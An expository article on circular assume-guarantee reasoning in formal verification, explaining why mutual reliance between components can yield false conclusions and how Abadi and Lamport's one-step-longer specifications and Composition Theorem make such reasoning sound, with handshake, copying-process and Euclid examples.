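# Circular assume-guarantee reasoning: when components can soundly rely on each other

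## What does it mean for one component to rely on another?

Circular assume-guarantee reasoning is a way of proving that a system of interacting parts works correctly. For a system with two parts, an engineer proves each part correct on the assumption that the other is, then concludes that both are correct. The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets its specification. Assume-guarantee reasoning in general goes back to the early 1980s, and *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) still describes it as one of the central tools of model checking, in which a computer searches all of a design's possible behaviors for violations of its specification. Without restrictions, the circular form can lead from true statements to a false conclusion.

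### Components and their behaviours

A component is a part of a system, such as a program, a circuit or a process, that controls its own outputs and reads the outputs of others. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the other components. Words like "rely" and "promise" are technical terms in this field. A circuit relies on its neighbours when a proof about the circuit uses an assumption about their behaviour as a premise.

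A small system with two components is the two-phase handshake, a standard protocol for sending values over a channel, which Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use as an example. The sender controls a value, *val*, and a bit, *sig*. The receiver controls one bit, *ack*. When the two bits are equal, the channel is free. To send, the sender puts a number on *val* and flips *sig*, so that the bits differ. The receiver reads the number and flips *ack*, which makes the bits equal again. Sending 37 and then 4 looks like this:

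| | start | 37 sent | 37 acknowledged | 4 sent | 4 acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ack* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *sig* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *val* | – | 37 | 37 | 4 | 4 |

Each column is a state, an assignment of values to the variables. A behaviour is a possible history of the system, written as an infinite sequence of states (a system that has halted repeats its last state forever). A property is a condition that each behaviour either satisfies or violates, so one can identify it with the set of behaviours that satisfy it. Some things people ordinarily want to know about a system are not properties in this sense. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) explains that "the average response time in this run is under a millisecond" is a property, but an average over all possible runs is not, because no single run can satisfy or violate it.

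A component also corresponds to a set of behaviours: the ones it allows. The sender allows any history in which *sig* and *val* change only at steps that begin with equal bits. It places no limit on *ack*, which it does not control, so its set includes histories in which *ack* flips at every step. The receiver allows any history in which *ack* changes only at steps that begin with unequal bits. The composition is the two running together, and its behaviours are those that both components allow. This excludes the histories in which *ack* flips at every step, since the receiver does not allow them. It also excludes any step at which both sides act at once, because the bits cannot be both equal and unequal when a step begins. The remaining behaviours follow the alternation in the table, with pauses of any length.

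Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) prove in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that, for their model of processes, the behaviours of a composition are exactly the intersection of the components' behaviours. They note that most hardware description languages work the same way. Nearly every argument about assumptions and guarantees relies on this fact.

### Why engineers verify the parts separately

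A system with two components and three variables is small enough to draw by hand, but larger systems quickly become too big for that. If each of *n* components can be in any of *K* states, the system can have up to *K* to the power *n* joint states. Tripakis (2019) works out a few cases in the lecture slides *Formal System Modeling*. Ten processes with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Doubling the states per process gives about ten trillion, but doubling the number of processes gives 100 quintillion, so the number of components matters far more than the number of states in each.

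In *Model Checking*, the paper that accompanied their 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis call this "state explosion" the major problem of their field. They suggest that a program that lists states one at a time may be adequate for a system with about a million states, a number that six ten-state components can reach. Better representations have raised the limit enormously for particular kinds of system, but arguments from complexity theory show that no method avoids the problem in the worst case.

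Checking one component at a time avoids multiplying the components' state counts. Ten components with ten states each have a hundred states in total, plus any added by the descriptions of their environments. Hardly any component works properly in every environment, so to prove something useful about a component, one has to say what kind of environment it needs. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a circuit whose input line carries a voltage halfway between 0 and 1 may produce any output.

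### Assumptions, guarantees and the one-way chain

The standard notation is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, read as "component M guarantees G assuming A". The assumption A is the property M needs its environment to satisfy, and the guarantee G is the property M then satisfies. Many engineers call the pair (A, G) a contract. The triple is true if every behaviour of M that satisfies A also satisfies G or, treating all three as sets of behaviours, if M ∩ A ⊆ G.

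If the environment violates A, the triple places no constraint on M's behaviour. Writing down an assumption does not make it true. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a keyboard whose specification assumes that the user never presses two keys at once. The designer promises only that the keyboard will work properly for people who press one key at a time; the keyboard cannot prevent them from pressing two. When M needs no assumption, the first part of the triple is "true", which every behaviour satisfies.

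Triples become useful when one component's guarantee supplies another's assumption. Suppose the sender in the handshake only ever puts numbers from 0 to 99 on *val*, whatever the receiver does, and suppose the receiver shows each number on a two-digit display. Let H be "*val* never holds a number outside 0 to 99" and G be "the display never overflows". Then:

> ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨H⟩
> ⟨H⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩
> therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩

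Here M₁ is the sender, M₂ is the receiver, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is their composition. The first two lines are the premises, which somebody must prove before applying the rule. The rule is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Every behaviour of the composition is a behaviour of both M₁ and M₂, because the composition has only behaviours that both components allow. Since it is a behaviour of M₁, it satisfies H by the first premise. Since it is also a behaviour of M₂ and satisfies H, it satisfies G by the second premise. This argument holds for any properties H and G.

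The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length in which each component relies only on those before it. Namjoshi and Trefler observe that the components form a pipeline for the purposes of the proof, even if messages actually go both ways. The hard part is choosing H, which must be weak enough for the first component to guarantee and strong enough for the second to use.

### When the reliance runs both ways

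Real designs often don't line up like this, and neither does the handshake when examined more closely. In an actual circuit, the sender checks the bits and acts on them in separate steps. It reads *ack*, finds the channel free, and writes a moment later. If *ack* flips in that moment, the sender writes while the bits differ, which the protocol forbids. Abadi and Lamport describe this hazard for a queue built on the handshake, and add that hardware whose inputs change at the wrong time can enter unstable states and produce unpredictable output.

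So the sender can guarantee G₁, "*sig* and *val* change only while the bits are equal", if it can assume G₂, "*ack* changes only while the bits differ". Under that assumption, the bits stay equal from the sender's check until its write, so the write satisfies G₁. Similarly, the receiver checks that the bits differ and flips *ack* a moment later, so it can guarantee G₂ only if it can assume that the sender maintains G₁ in the meantime.

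Such back-and-forth protocols are common wherever designers connect hardware, and Namjoshi and Trefler give them as a reason for wanting circular rules. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives a weightier example from the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its nodes must keep their clocks synchronised and agree on which nodes currently belong to the group, and each of these depends on the other. Rushby objects to breaking the circle with an intermediate property, as in the chain above, because the dependency is a real phenomenon and "cannot simply be legislated away".

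The tempting rule for such cases, which Rushby writes out before examining it, is this:

> ⟨G₂⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩
> ⟨G₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩
> therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G₁ and G₂⟩

This is the unrestricted circular rule. Its conclusion has no assumptions left, but the argument that justified the chain does not apply here, because it would be circular. To show that a behaviour of the composition satisfies G₁, we would first have to show that it satisfies G₂, which would require first showing that it satisfies G₁.

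### Safety, liveness and induction

Both guarantees in the handshake are safety properties, which state that something will not happen. Other guarantees are liveness properties, which state that something must happen, for instance that every value sent eventually gets an acknowledgement. Lamport (1977) introduced both terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turned the slogans into definitions. A property is a safety property if every behaviour that violates it does so at some definite step, after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, if the sender changes *val* while the bits differ, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The first step at which a guarantee becomes false is its breach. A property is a liveness property if every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. A receiver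 that has ignored a value for a million steps may still acknowledge it at the next one, so no finite observation can refute the claim that it eventually will, and there is no breach.

Many properties combine safety and liveness. For example, "the display stays blank until a value arrives, and a value does arrive" forbids the display from showing anything too early and requires a value to arrive eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Safety alone is rarely enough because, as Abadi and Lamport point out, a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property. A sender that never sends anything, for instance, satisfies G₁.

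The usual way to prove a safety property is by induction. One shows that the property holds at the start and that no step can take the system from a state where it holds to one where it fails. There is then no first step at which it could fail, so it never does. Lamport's example is a buffer with room for *b* messages, which a producer fills and a consumer empties. The property to prove is that the number of messages stays between 0 and *b*. The buffer starts empty, the producer adds a message only after finding room, and the consumer removes one only after finding a message. The proof must also account for the possibility that one component acts between the other's check and the action that follows. Lamport therefore verifies that no step of one component can falsify a statement on which the proof for the other depends. Such interference is harmless in the buffer because the consumer can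 only make more room between the producer's check and its adding a message.

Liveness needs a different kind of proof, typically one that finds some quantity which keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

### Where the idea came from

Rushby credits the key idea of assume-guarantee reasoning to two papers: Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy's of 1981, on networks of processes that communicate by exchanging messages, and Cliff Jones's of 1983, on programs that interfere with each other. Abadi and Lamport describe Misra and Chandy's rule as a form of circular reasoning for safety properties. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, a follow-up by Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), uses induction on the number of messages transmitted in its rules for safety. For liveness, it uses techniques like those for proving that an ordinary program terminates.

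When Jones wrote *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), existing methods for programs with shared variables proved each finished component correct in isolation and then checked that the proofs did not interfere with one another. Jones objected that a failure at this last check could expose a mistaken assumption after people had built much work on it. Jones therefore put the assumptions in the specification from the outset, giving each component a "rely-condition", which limits the changes that others may make to the shared variables, and a "guarantee-condition", which limits the changes it may make itself.

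One of Jones's examples is a parallel search for the first entry in an array that passes some test. Several tasks share a variable *t*, which holds the lowest successful position found so far. Each task relies on the others never to increase *t*, and guarantees that it will change *t* only by lowering it to a position that passes the test. Before anyone writes the code for the tasks, Jones requires a proof that each one's guarantee is at least as strong as what the others rely on. The search meets this requirement because a task that only lowers *t* never increases it. Jones acknowledged that the method at that stage worked only for a narrow class of problems and did not yet handle deadlock, where components wait for each other and none can proceed.

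## How can two true promises support a false conclusion?

The unrestricted circular rule often gives the right answer, so its failures are easy to overlook. Abadi and Lamport show it succeeding and failing on the same pair of processes. One process controls a variable *c* and repeatedly copies the current value of *d* into it (c := d). The other controls *d* and repeats d := c. Both variables start at 0.

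### One pair of processes, two pairs of guarantees

Suppose the guarantees are "*c* is always 0" and "*d* is always 0". If *d* is always 0, the first process copies only zeros, so *c* stays at 0. Likewise, *d* stays at 0 if *c* does. Both premises of the rule are therefore true. Its conclusion, that both variables are always 0, is also true, because the two processes keep overwriting zeros with zeros.

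The rule gives a false conclusion if the guarantees are instead "*c* is eventually 1" and "*d* is eventually 1". Here "eventually 1" has to mean reaching 1 and staying there, because a process could miss a value that appeared only for a moment. If *d* reaches 1 and stays there, the first process will copy the 1 into *c*, and all its later copies will be 1. Likewise, if *c* reaches 1 and stays there, the second process will bring *d* to 1 and keep it there. Both premises are true again, so the rule implies that both variables eventually reach 1. But neither process ever has a 1 to copy, so both variables stay at 0.

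Abadi and Lamport can defend the conclusion in the "always 0" case without looking at the code. Suppose that one of the variables did leave 0, and that *c* was the first to do so. Until then *d* had always been 0, so the first process broke its guarantee while its assumption still held. If *d* was the first to change, the second process did the same. Either way, a process broke its promise, so neither variable can leave 0 if both promises are true. This argument doesn't work for "eventually 1", because there is no moment at which *c* fails to become 1. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

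In Rushby's version, one process waits until *y* is 1 and then sets *x* to 1, while the other waits until *x* is 1 and then sets *y* to 1. Each process will set its variable to 1 if the other does, but both variables start at 0, so the two "can forever wait for the other to make the first move", which is a simple case of deadlock.

A single word can decide whether the circular conclusion is true. In an earlier example by Abadi and Lamport, one component sends the message "1" only after it receives a "2", and the other sends "2" only after it receives a "1". The first guarantees that it never sends a "1" if it never receives a "2", and the second guarantees the same with the messages swapped. By the circular rule, neither message is ever sent, which is true. If we replace "never" with "eventually" throughout, both guarantees still hold, but the rule now implies that both messages are eventually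 sent. This is false because the components behave as before, each waiting for the other, so neither sends anything.

The mistake can also occur in proofs about realistic programs. *TaDA Live* (2019) presents a logic for proving that concurrent programs terminate. In these programs, a loop in one thread might not end until another thread meets an obligation. The paper warns that if the second thread is also relying on the first to meet an obligation, the proof becomes an unsound circular argument.

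### Where the logic fails

To find the fault, consider one behaviour at a time. Abadi and Lamport define the property "G₁ if G₂" so that a behaviour satisfies it by satisfying G₁ or by violating G₂. That leaves four cases:

| G₁ | G₂ | G₁ if G₂ | G₂ if G₁ | G₁ and G₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | false | true | false |
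| false | false | true | true | false |

The two conditional promises rule out the middle rows, where exactly one guarantee fails, but not the bottom row, where both fail. G₁ and G₂ are therefore either both true or both false, but the promises don't determine which. The behaviour in which *c* and *d* stay at 0 belongs in the top row if the guarantees are "always 0" and in the bottom row if they are "eventually 1".

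Abadi and Lamport describe the step from the two implications to "G₁ and G₂" as "apparently absurd". Yet the step works for "always 0". The table doesn't show why, because it records whether each guarantee fails somewhere in a history, but not when. In a history where *c* changes to 1 at step 5 and *d* changes to 1 at step 6, both guarantees fail, so both implications are true and the history belongs in the bottom row.

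However, no process that keeps its promise could have produced this history. When *c* changed at step 5, *d* had always been 0 and might have remained 0 forever. A process that could change *c* at that point would, in some environments, break its guarantee even though its assumption held for the whole history. Abadi and Lamport explain that the circular rule is sound for such cases because the histories it excludes without logical justification are ones that components meeting their specifications never produce. In their later paper, they put the order of events into the specification itself by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

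### A counterexample without time

So far every failure has involved waiting for something, which might suggest that the trouble lies in liveness. A smaller counterexample comes from Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003), and it has no waiting in it. Maier writes the circular rule in bare algebra:

> p₂ ∧ s₁ ≤ p₁
> p₁ ∧ s₂ ≤ p₂
> therefore s₁ ∧ s₂ ≤ p₁ ∧ p₂

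Here s₁ and s₂ are systems, p₁ and p₂ are properties, ∧ combines two things, and ≤ means "satisfies". For sets of behaviours, ∧ is intersection and ≤ means "is contained in". The algebra also has a greatest element, 1, which corresponds to the set of all behaviours, so a system equal to 1 has no constraints.

Let both systems be 1, and let both properties be the same property *p*, where *p* is not 1. Combining *p* with 1 leaves *p* unchanged, so each premise reduces to p ≤ p, which is true. The conclusion reduces to 1 ≤ p, which would mean that every possible behaviour satisfies *p*, and this is false because *p* is not 1.

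For example, suppose two components can do anything, and let *p* be "the display never overflows". Each component guarantees *p* on the assumption that *p* holds. Both promises are true, but neither gives any reason to believe *p*.

This example involves no steps, order of events or notion of computation, so the problem is in the form of the rule. Maier concludes that the rule needs a side condition, an extra requirement that excludes such cases. Several researchers have found side conditions that work, and their proofs usually use induction, which needs some kind of order.

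### Why safety properties are not enough

A side condition allowing only safety properties would permit "always 0" and exclude "eventually 1", but it would not make the rule sound, because "the display never overflows" is also a safety property. In *A Logical View of Composition* (1993), Abadi and Plotkin restrict their rule to safety properties and note that it still fails if the two guarantees are the same. This may seem like a technicality, since in a real design each component would presumably make promises about its own outputs, and only one component would own the display.

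The rule can fail even when each component promises something only about its own output. Suppose one component controls *x* and keeps it equal to *y* at every instant, with no delay, while another controls *y* and keeps it equal to *x* in the same way. Their guarantees are "*x* is always 0" and "*y* is always 0", which are both safety properties. Each component meets its guarantee if the other does, so both premises are true. But the composition allows every history in which *x* and *y* are equal, including the one in which both are always 1.

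Starting both variables at 0 does not help. They could stay at 0 for a thousand steps and then jump to 1 together, with each component keeping its output equal to the other's at every instant. The argument that worked for the copying processes began with the first variable to leave 0, so it does not apply here, where both leave at the same time.

The guarantees in this illustration are invented, but the equations are a known hazard in hardware design. *Getting started with SMV* (McMillan, 1999), a tutorial for a hardware verification program, discusses them in a language whose statements take zero time. The equations x = y and y = x have two solutions, with both variables at 0 or both at 1. If the second equation is "y = not x", there is no solution. In a physical circuit, such equations correspond to a loop of logic with no register to delay the signal.

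SMV rejects these loops. Its manual explains in *The circular dependency rule* that *x* and *y* each depend on the other's value at the same instant, so there is no fixed order in which to compute them. The ban also covers some harmless loops, such as those where another signal determines which variable to compute first.

The same tutorial has a pair of equations with a delay, for which the circular proof works. At each instant, *x* takes the value that *y* had one instant earlier, and *y* takes the earlier value of *x*. Both start at 1. McMillan uses "*y* is always 1" to prove "*x* is always 1", and vice versa. When SMV checks *x* at time *t*, it assumes the claim about *y* only up to time *t* − 1. So *x* is 1 at time 3 because *y* was 1 at time 2, which follows from *x* being 1 at time 1, which follows from *y* being 1 at the start. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*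 (1999) generalizes this by requiring every cycle of assumptions to contain at least one such delay.

### What a repair has to supply

McMillan's chain of reasoning ends at the starting value of *y*, which the design fixes. Any repair of the circular rule needs a first step like this, which doesn't depend on any other component. Rushby finds the same pattern in the Time-Triggered Architecture. Clock synchronisation in one round depends on group membership in the round before, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that, so the dependence runs back towards the start and is never circular.

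Rushby's two processes each wait for the other, so neither can go first. If either set its variable to 1 without waiting, the other would follow, and the ordinary one-way chain would prove that both reach 1. For termination proofs, *TaDA Live* prevents this circularity by sorting obligations into layers. A thread may rely on another's obligation only if it is in a strictly lower layer than any obligation the thread itself may be holding, so two threads cannot each rely on the other in this way.

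A delay between components does not by itself give a circular argument a starting point. Abadi and Lamport point out that the premises of a circular rule are trivially true if every assumption and guarantee is "false", the property that no behaviour satisfies. Each component then has to satisfy "false" only if "false" already holds, yet the rule concludes that the system satisfies it. To prevent this, a repaired rule must require each component to satisfy its guarantee in the first state, before any assumption applies.

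A repair also requires that each breach of a guarantee happen at an identifiable step and be traceable to a single component. The guarantee "eventually 1" doesn't meet the first requirement, because there is no step at which it becomes false. The equations x = y and y = x violate the second, because when both variables jump to 1 in the same step, both guarantees fail even though each component has obeyed its equation. Abadi and Lamport can avoid this case by modelling a system so that no single step changes the outputs of two components. Then only the component that controls *c* can break a guarantee about *c*, and no other guarantee fails at the same step.

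A sequence of states may not show which component broke its promise. In their earlier paper, Abadi and Lamport describe a clock circuit that increases a number each time its environment acknowledges reading the last one. They compare it with an "anti-clock", which sends the acknowledgements and relies on its environment to increase the number. Both circuits display the same sequence of states, but if the number increases too early, the failure is the clock's in the first case and the environment's in the second. Abadi and Lamport therefore record which agent performed each step as well as the resulting state.

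Abadi and Plotkin's side condition uses such records. It requires that the first step to violate a component's guarantee be one that the component itself performed. In their example, each of two processes writes its own integer variable and promises never to decrease it as long as the other process never decreases its own. If either variable ever decreased, there would be a first decrease. The process that made it would have broken its promise while its assumption still held, because the other variable had not yet decreased.

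## How did Abadi and Lamport make mutual reliance sound?

Abadi and Lamport begin their 1993 paper with a rule they call the Composition Principle, which puts into general form what an engineer would like to conclude about a system built from parts. Each component has a guarantee and an assumption about its environment. The system as a whole also has a guarantee, and an assumption about whatever lies outside it. The principle has three conditions:

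1. The system's guarantee holds if every component's guarantee holds.
2. Every component's assumption holds if the system's assumption and all the components' guarantees hold.
3. Every component meets its guarantee under its assumption.

The conclusion is that the system meets its guarantee under its assumption. In the handshake, nothing lies outside the sender and receiver, so the system's assumption is "true". Condition 2 holds because each side's assumption is the other side's guarantee.

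Abadi and Lamport immediately point out that this reasoning is circular. Condition 2 derives the assumptions from the guarantees, but the guarantees hold only under the assumptions. They are therefore not surprised that the principle sometimes fails.

It does work for ordinary sequential programs, where it is the basis of a standard rule for joining two pieces of code. The rule requires a proof that the first piece always ends in a state from which the second can safely start. Only the second piece relies on the other, because the first has finished before the second begins.

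For components that run at the same time, the 1993 paper further requires the assumptions to be safety properties that only steps of the environment can break. It also requires that only a component's own steps can break the safety part of its guarantee. These conditions prevent two components from guaranteeing each other the same property, since no property that can fail meets both. But the paper still writes each specification as the plain conditional "guarantee if assumption".

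### One step longer

Abadi and Lamport later revised the specification. They objected that the plain conditional allows a component to break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks its assumption later. In their 1995 paper, the component must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than the environment keeps its assumption.

The exact definition has two parts. Let E be the assumption and M the guarantee. A behaviour satisfies the one-step-longer specification if

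- for every number *n*, starting from 0, if E holds for the first *n* states, then M holds for the first *n* + 1 states; and
- if E holds for the whole behaviour, then so does M.

Abadi and Lamport write this with an arrow marked with a plus sign, E +→ M. A property "holds for the first *n* states" if those states have some continuation that satisfies it. For safety properties, the first part of the definition implies the second, so the second part matters only when M includes liveness.

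By convention, a history with no states satisfies every property, even "false". So when *n* is 0, the assumption holds automatically, and M must hold in the first state whatever the environment does. A component whose assumption and guarantee are both "false" can't meet such a specification, because no first state satisfies "false". The definition therefore supplies the starting point that the unrestricted circular rule lacked.

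Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, compare the new form with two weaker ones. One is the plain conditional. The other requires M to hold as long as E does, but not any longer. The difference shows in the copying processes from the previous section. Take the process that controls *c*, with the assumption "*d* is always 0" and the guarantee "*c* is always 0":

| History | M if E | M as long as E | M one step longer than E |
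|---|---|---|---|
| *d* leaves 0 at state 5, *c* at state 6 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| both leave 0 at state 5 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| *c* leaves 0 at state 5, *d* at state 6 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| *c* leaves 0 at state 5, *d* never does | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Abadi and Lamport argue that all three forms allow exactly the same implementations, even though the strictest appears to demand more of the component. To take advantage of the plain conditional, the process would have to change *c* at state 5 because it knew that *d* would change at state 6, which it can't know because it doesn't control *d*. To take advantage of the "as long as" form, it would have to react to a change in *d* at the instant it happened, which it also can't do. Choosing the strictest form therefore excludes no implementations, and it gives the simplest rules for composition.

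The claim about instant reactions depends on how one models time. In a language whose statements take no time, such as McMillan's SMV, a component that keeps *x* equal to *y* does react instantly. It satisfies "*x* is 0 as long as *y* is" but not the version that requires *x* to stay 0 one step longer than *y*, so the choice between the two forms matters for such components.

Abadi and Lamport make the claim about foresight precise in their 1993 paper by describing a behaviour as the outcome of a game between a system and its environment. The environment chooses the initial state, and then the two take turns. On its turn, the environment may add any finite number of steps, while the system may add one step or none. The system wins if the resulting behaviour satisfies its specification.

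Suppose the system changes *c* to 1 while *d* is still 0. The environment can now make the plain conditional false by leaving *d* at 0 forever. If it changes *d* instead, the conditional becomes true, but only because of what the environment did. A correct implementation has to satisfy the conditional whatever the environment does, so it can never produce a history in which it relied on the environment to change *d* in this way. Deleting these histories from the specification therefore doesn't change which systems meet it. Abadi and Lamport prove that if E is a safety property that only the environment can break, and M is one that only the system can break, then deleting those histories from "M if E" leaves exactly the histories in which M holds as long as E does.

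### Who commits the first breach?

With specifications in this form, the circular rule for two components has a short proof. Let G₁ and G₂ be safety properties, and suppose the first component satisfies G₂ +→ G₁ and the second satisfies G₁ +→ G₂. Then every behaviour of their composition satisfies both G₁ and G₂.

Both components allow every behaviour of the composition, so each behaviour satisfies both specifications. Suppose that some behaviour violates G₁ or G₂. Because G₁ and G₂ are safety properties, each violated guarantee is breached at a particular state. Let the first breach occur at the *k*th state. Then both guarantees held for the first *k* − 1 states.

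If G₁ fails at state *k*, the first component's assumption, G₂, still held for the first *k* − 1 states. The component's specification therefore requires G₁ to hold for the first *k* states, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to the second component if G₂ fails at state *k*, and either argument works if both fail there. So there is no first state at which a guarantee fails, and both guarantees always hold.

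The argument also covers a breach in the first state, where *k* is 1. Both assumptions hold for the first zero states by convention, so both guarantees must hold in state 1.

The same proof also works as an induction. Both guarantees hold for zero states, and if both hold for *n* states, both hold for *n* + 1. But looking for the first breach makes it easier to see what the extra step is for. If each guarantee had to hold only as long as the other, the proof couldn't rule out a joint breach, such as *x* and *y* jumping to 1 together. Under the plain conditional, a component could even break its guarantee first and still satisfy its specification, as long as the other component later broke its guarantee too.

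### The part of a guarantee that finite histories can test

Useful components usually guarantee some liveness as well as safety. To extend the proof to them, Abadi and Lamport separate the part of a property that a finite history can violate, which they call its closure. A behaviour satisfies the closure of F, written C(F), if every finite beginning of it has some continuation that satisfies F. The continuation may differ for each beginning and need not be what actually happens next.

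C(F) is the strongest safety property that F implies, so any other safety property that follows from F also follows from C(F).

If F is a safety property, such as "*c* is always 0", its closure is F itself. For "the display stays blank until a value arrives, and a value does arrive", the closure keeps only the part before the comma. A display that stays blank forever violates the full property but satisfies the closure, because at every moment a value might still arrive. The closure of a pure liveness property, such as "*c* is eventually 1", is "true", which excludes nothing, because any finite history could continue with *c* changing to 1 and staying there.

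### The Composition Theorem

The 1995 paper by Abadi and Lamport turns the Composition Principle into a theorem. The system has an assumption E and a guarantee M. Each of its *n* components has an assumption Eᵢ and a guarantee Mᵢ. The theorem reads:

> (1) C(E) and C(M₁), …, C(Mₙ) together imply each Eᵢ
> (2a) C(E)₊ and C(M₁), …, C(Mₙ) together imply C(M)
> (2b) E and M₁, …, Mₙ together imply M
> therefore E₁ +→ M₁, …, Eₙ +→ Mₙ together imply E +→ M

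Hypothesis 1 is a stricter version of condition 2 of the principle. Each component's assumption must follow from the system's assumption and the components' guarantees, but the proof may use only their closures, so no component's assumption can depend on another component eventually doing something. More surprisingly, the guarantees include the component's own. One may use the safety part of Mᵢ to establish Eᵢ, even though the component guarantees Mᵢ only under Eᵢ. In the 1993 paper, Abadi and Lamport had found that the principle fails if one uses the full guarantees in this way, and that replacing them with their closures makes it valid.

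Hypothesis 2a is that the safety parts of the components' guarantees imply the safety part of the system's guarantee, and that it still holds one step beyond a failure of the system's assumption. The plus sign in C(E)₊ expresses the extra step. A behaviour satisfies C(E)₊ if it satisfies C(E), or if C(E) holds for the first *n* states and the relevant variables never change from state *n* + 1 onwards. In the second case, state *n* + 1 is the only new state after the first *n*, so proving C(M) for such a behaviour amounts to proving that C(M) still holds when that state is added.

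Hypothesis 2b covers whole behaviours and includes liveness again. It requires that if the system's assumption and all the components' guarantees hold in full, the system's guarantee holds too.

The proof extends the argument about the first breach. Suppose that the safety parts of the system's assumption and of all the components' guarantees have held for *n* states. By hypothesis 1, every component's assumption has also held for *n* states. The components' specifications then require the safety part of every guarantee to hold for *n* + 1 states. By induction from zero states, the safety parts of the guarantees hold for at least one step longer than the system's assumption, and by hypothesis 2a, so does C(M).

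If the system's assumption never fails, the safety parts of all the guarantees hold forever, so by hypothesis 1 every component's assumption does too. Each component must therefore satisfy its whole guarantee, including any liveness, and M then holds in full by hypothesis 2b. The proof uses liveness only here, after establishing every assumption from safety alone.

Abadi and Lamport believe they improved on earlier circular rules, such as Misra and Chandy's, by treating liveness and variables hidden inside a component in a general way. The details were hard to get right. Abadi and Lamport insisted on publishing proofs that spelled out every step, and the referee who finally checked them found three minor errors, all easy to correct.

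A special case of the theorem is much easier to prove. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses Ozay and colleagues' simplified version for two components, which is proved by a simple induction on the length of a computation. The paper also points out that this version omits a condition. If the components run at their own pace, inserting steps in which nothing changes must not affect whether an assumption holds. For example, the assumption "the signal changes at every step" would fail merely because another component acted in between. Abadi and Lamport's theorem doesn't need to state this condition, because their logic can't express a property that depends on such idle steps.

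### The theorem applied to the copying processes

In the "always 0" example, the system has no environment, so E is "true". The process that controls *c* assumes "*d* is always 0" and guarantees "*c* is always 0". The process that controls *d* assumes "*c* is always 0" and guarantees "*d* is always 0". M is "*c* and *d* are always 0".

All these properties are safety properties, so the closures change nothing. Hypothesis 1 requires "*c* is always 0" and "*d* is always 0" together to imply each of the two assumptions, which they do because the assumptions are those same two statements. Hypotheses 2a and 2b both require the two guarantees to imply M, which they do because M is their conjunction. In the 1994 paper, Abadi and Lamport call this proof trivial. The conclusion is "true" +→ M, which is the same as M.

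The theorem assumes that the processes meet their one-step-longer specifications. They do, because each starts its variable at 0 and can copy a different value only after that value has appeared in the other variable. The components that keep *x* and *y* equal with no delay don't meet such specifications, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

If we replace "always 0" with "eventually 1", the processes still meet their specifications. The demand for an extra step now has no effect, because any finite history can still be continued so that *c* reaches 1. The guarantee therefore "holds" for any number of states, and E +→ M reduces to the plain conditional. Hypotheses 2a and 2b are true, but hypothesis 1 is false. The closures of both guarantees are "true", so hypothesis 1 would require *d* to reach 1 in every possible behaviour, which it doesn't. The theorem therefore gives no conclusion about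 the two processes.

### Splitting a program that finds common divisors

The Composition Theorem is for components specified in advance, perhaps by someone who doesn't know where they will be used. Abadi and Lamport derive from it the Decomposition Theorem, which is for an engineer who already has a whole system and wants to verify it in pieces.

Their example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, written as two processes. One controls *a* and repeats "if *a* > *b*, subtract *b* from *a*". The other controls *b* and repeats "if *b* > *a*, subtract *a* from *b*". If *a* starts at 12 and *b* at 18, the second process reduces *b* to 6, and then the first reduces *a* to 6. The numbers are now equal, so neither process does anything more, and the answer is 6.

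In this simple version, a process reads both variables and subtracts in a single step. A more realistic process needs several steps. The detailed first process copies *b* into a private variable, then, in a separate step, compares *a* with the copy and subtracts the copy if *a* is larger. The detailed second process does the same with *a* and *b* swapped. The engineer wants to show that the two detailed processes together implement the two simple ones.

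Each detailed process does not implement its simple version on its own, which rules out the obvious approach of proving each implementation separately. Suppose *a* is 12 and *b* is 5, and the first process copies the 5. If something then changes *b* to 3, the process will still subtract 5 from *a*, leaving 7, whereas the simple version would subtract 3 and leave 9.

So the detailed process needs an assumption about when *b* can change. Abadi and Lamport use this one: *b* changes only while it is larger than *a*, and no step that changes *b* also changes *a*. Under this assumption, the process behaves correctly in every case:

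- If *a* was larger than *b* when the process made its copy, *b* can't change until *a* does. The copy is still accurate when the process subtracts it.
- If *b* was larger, it may shrink before the comparison. But the copy holds the old value, which is larger than *a*, so the process subtracts nothing and makes a new copy.
- If the two were equal, neither will change again.

The other process needs the corresponding assumption that *a* changes only while it is larger than *b*. Each detailed process is therefore correct only if the other limits its changes to the right times. Each would do so if it behaved like its simple version, but the engineer is still trying to prove that it does.

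The Decomposition Theorem justifies this circular reasoning. Its first hypothesis is that the safety parts of the simple processes imply all the assumptions. This is easy to check here, because the simple version of the second process never changes *a* and changes *b* only when *b* is larger than *a*, which is all the first process's assumption requires. The simple version of the first process satisfies the other assumption in the same way.

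Next, each detailed process must implement its simple version under its assumption. The three cases above show this for safety. For liveness, the first process must also eventually subtract if *a* is larger than *b*. We can prove this from its own steps and the same assumption.

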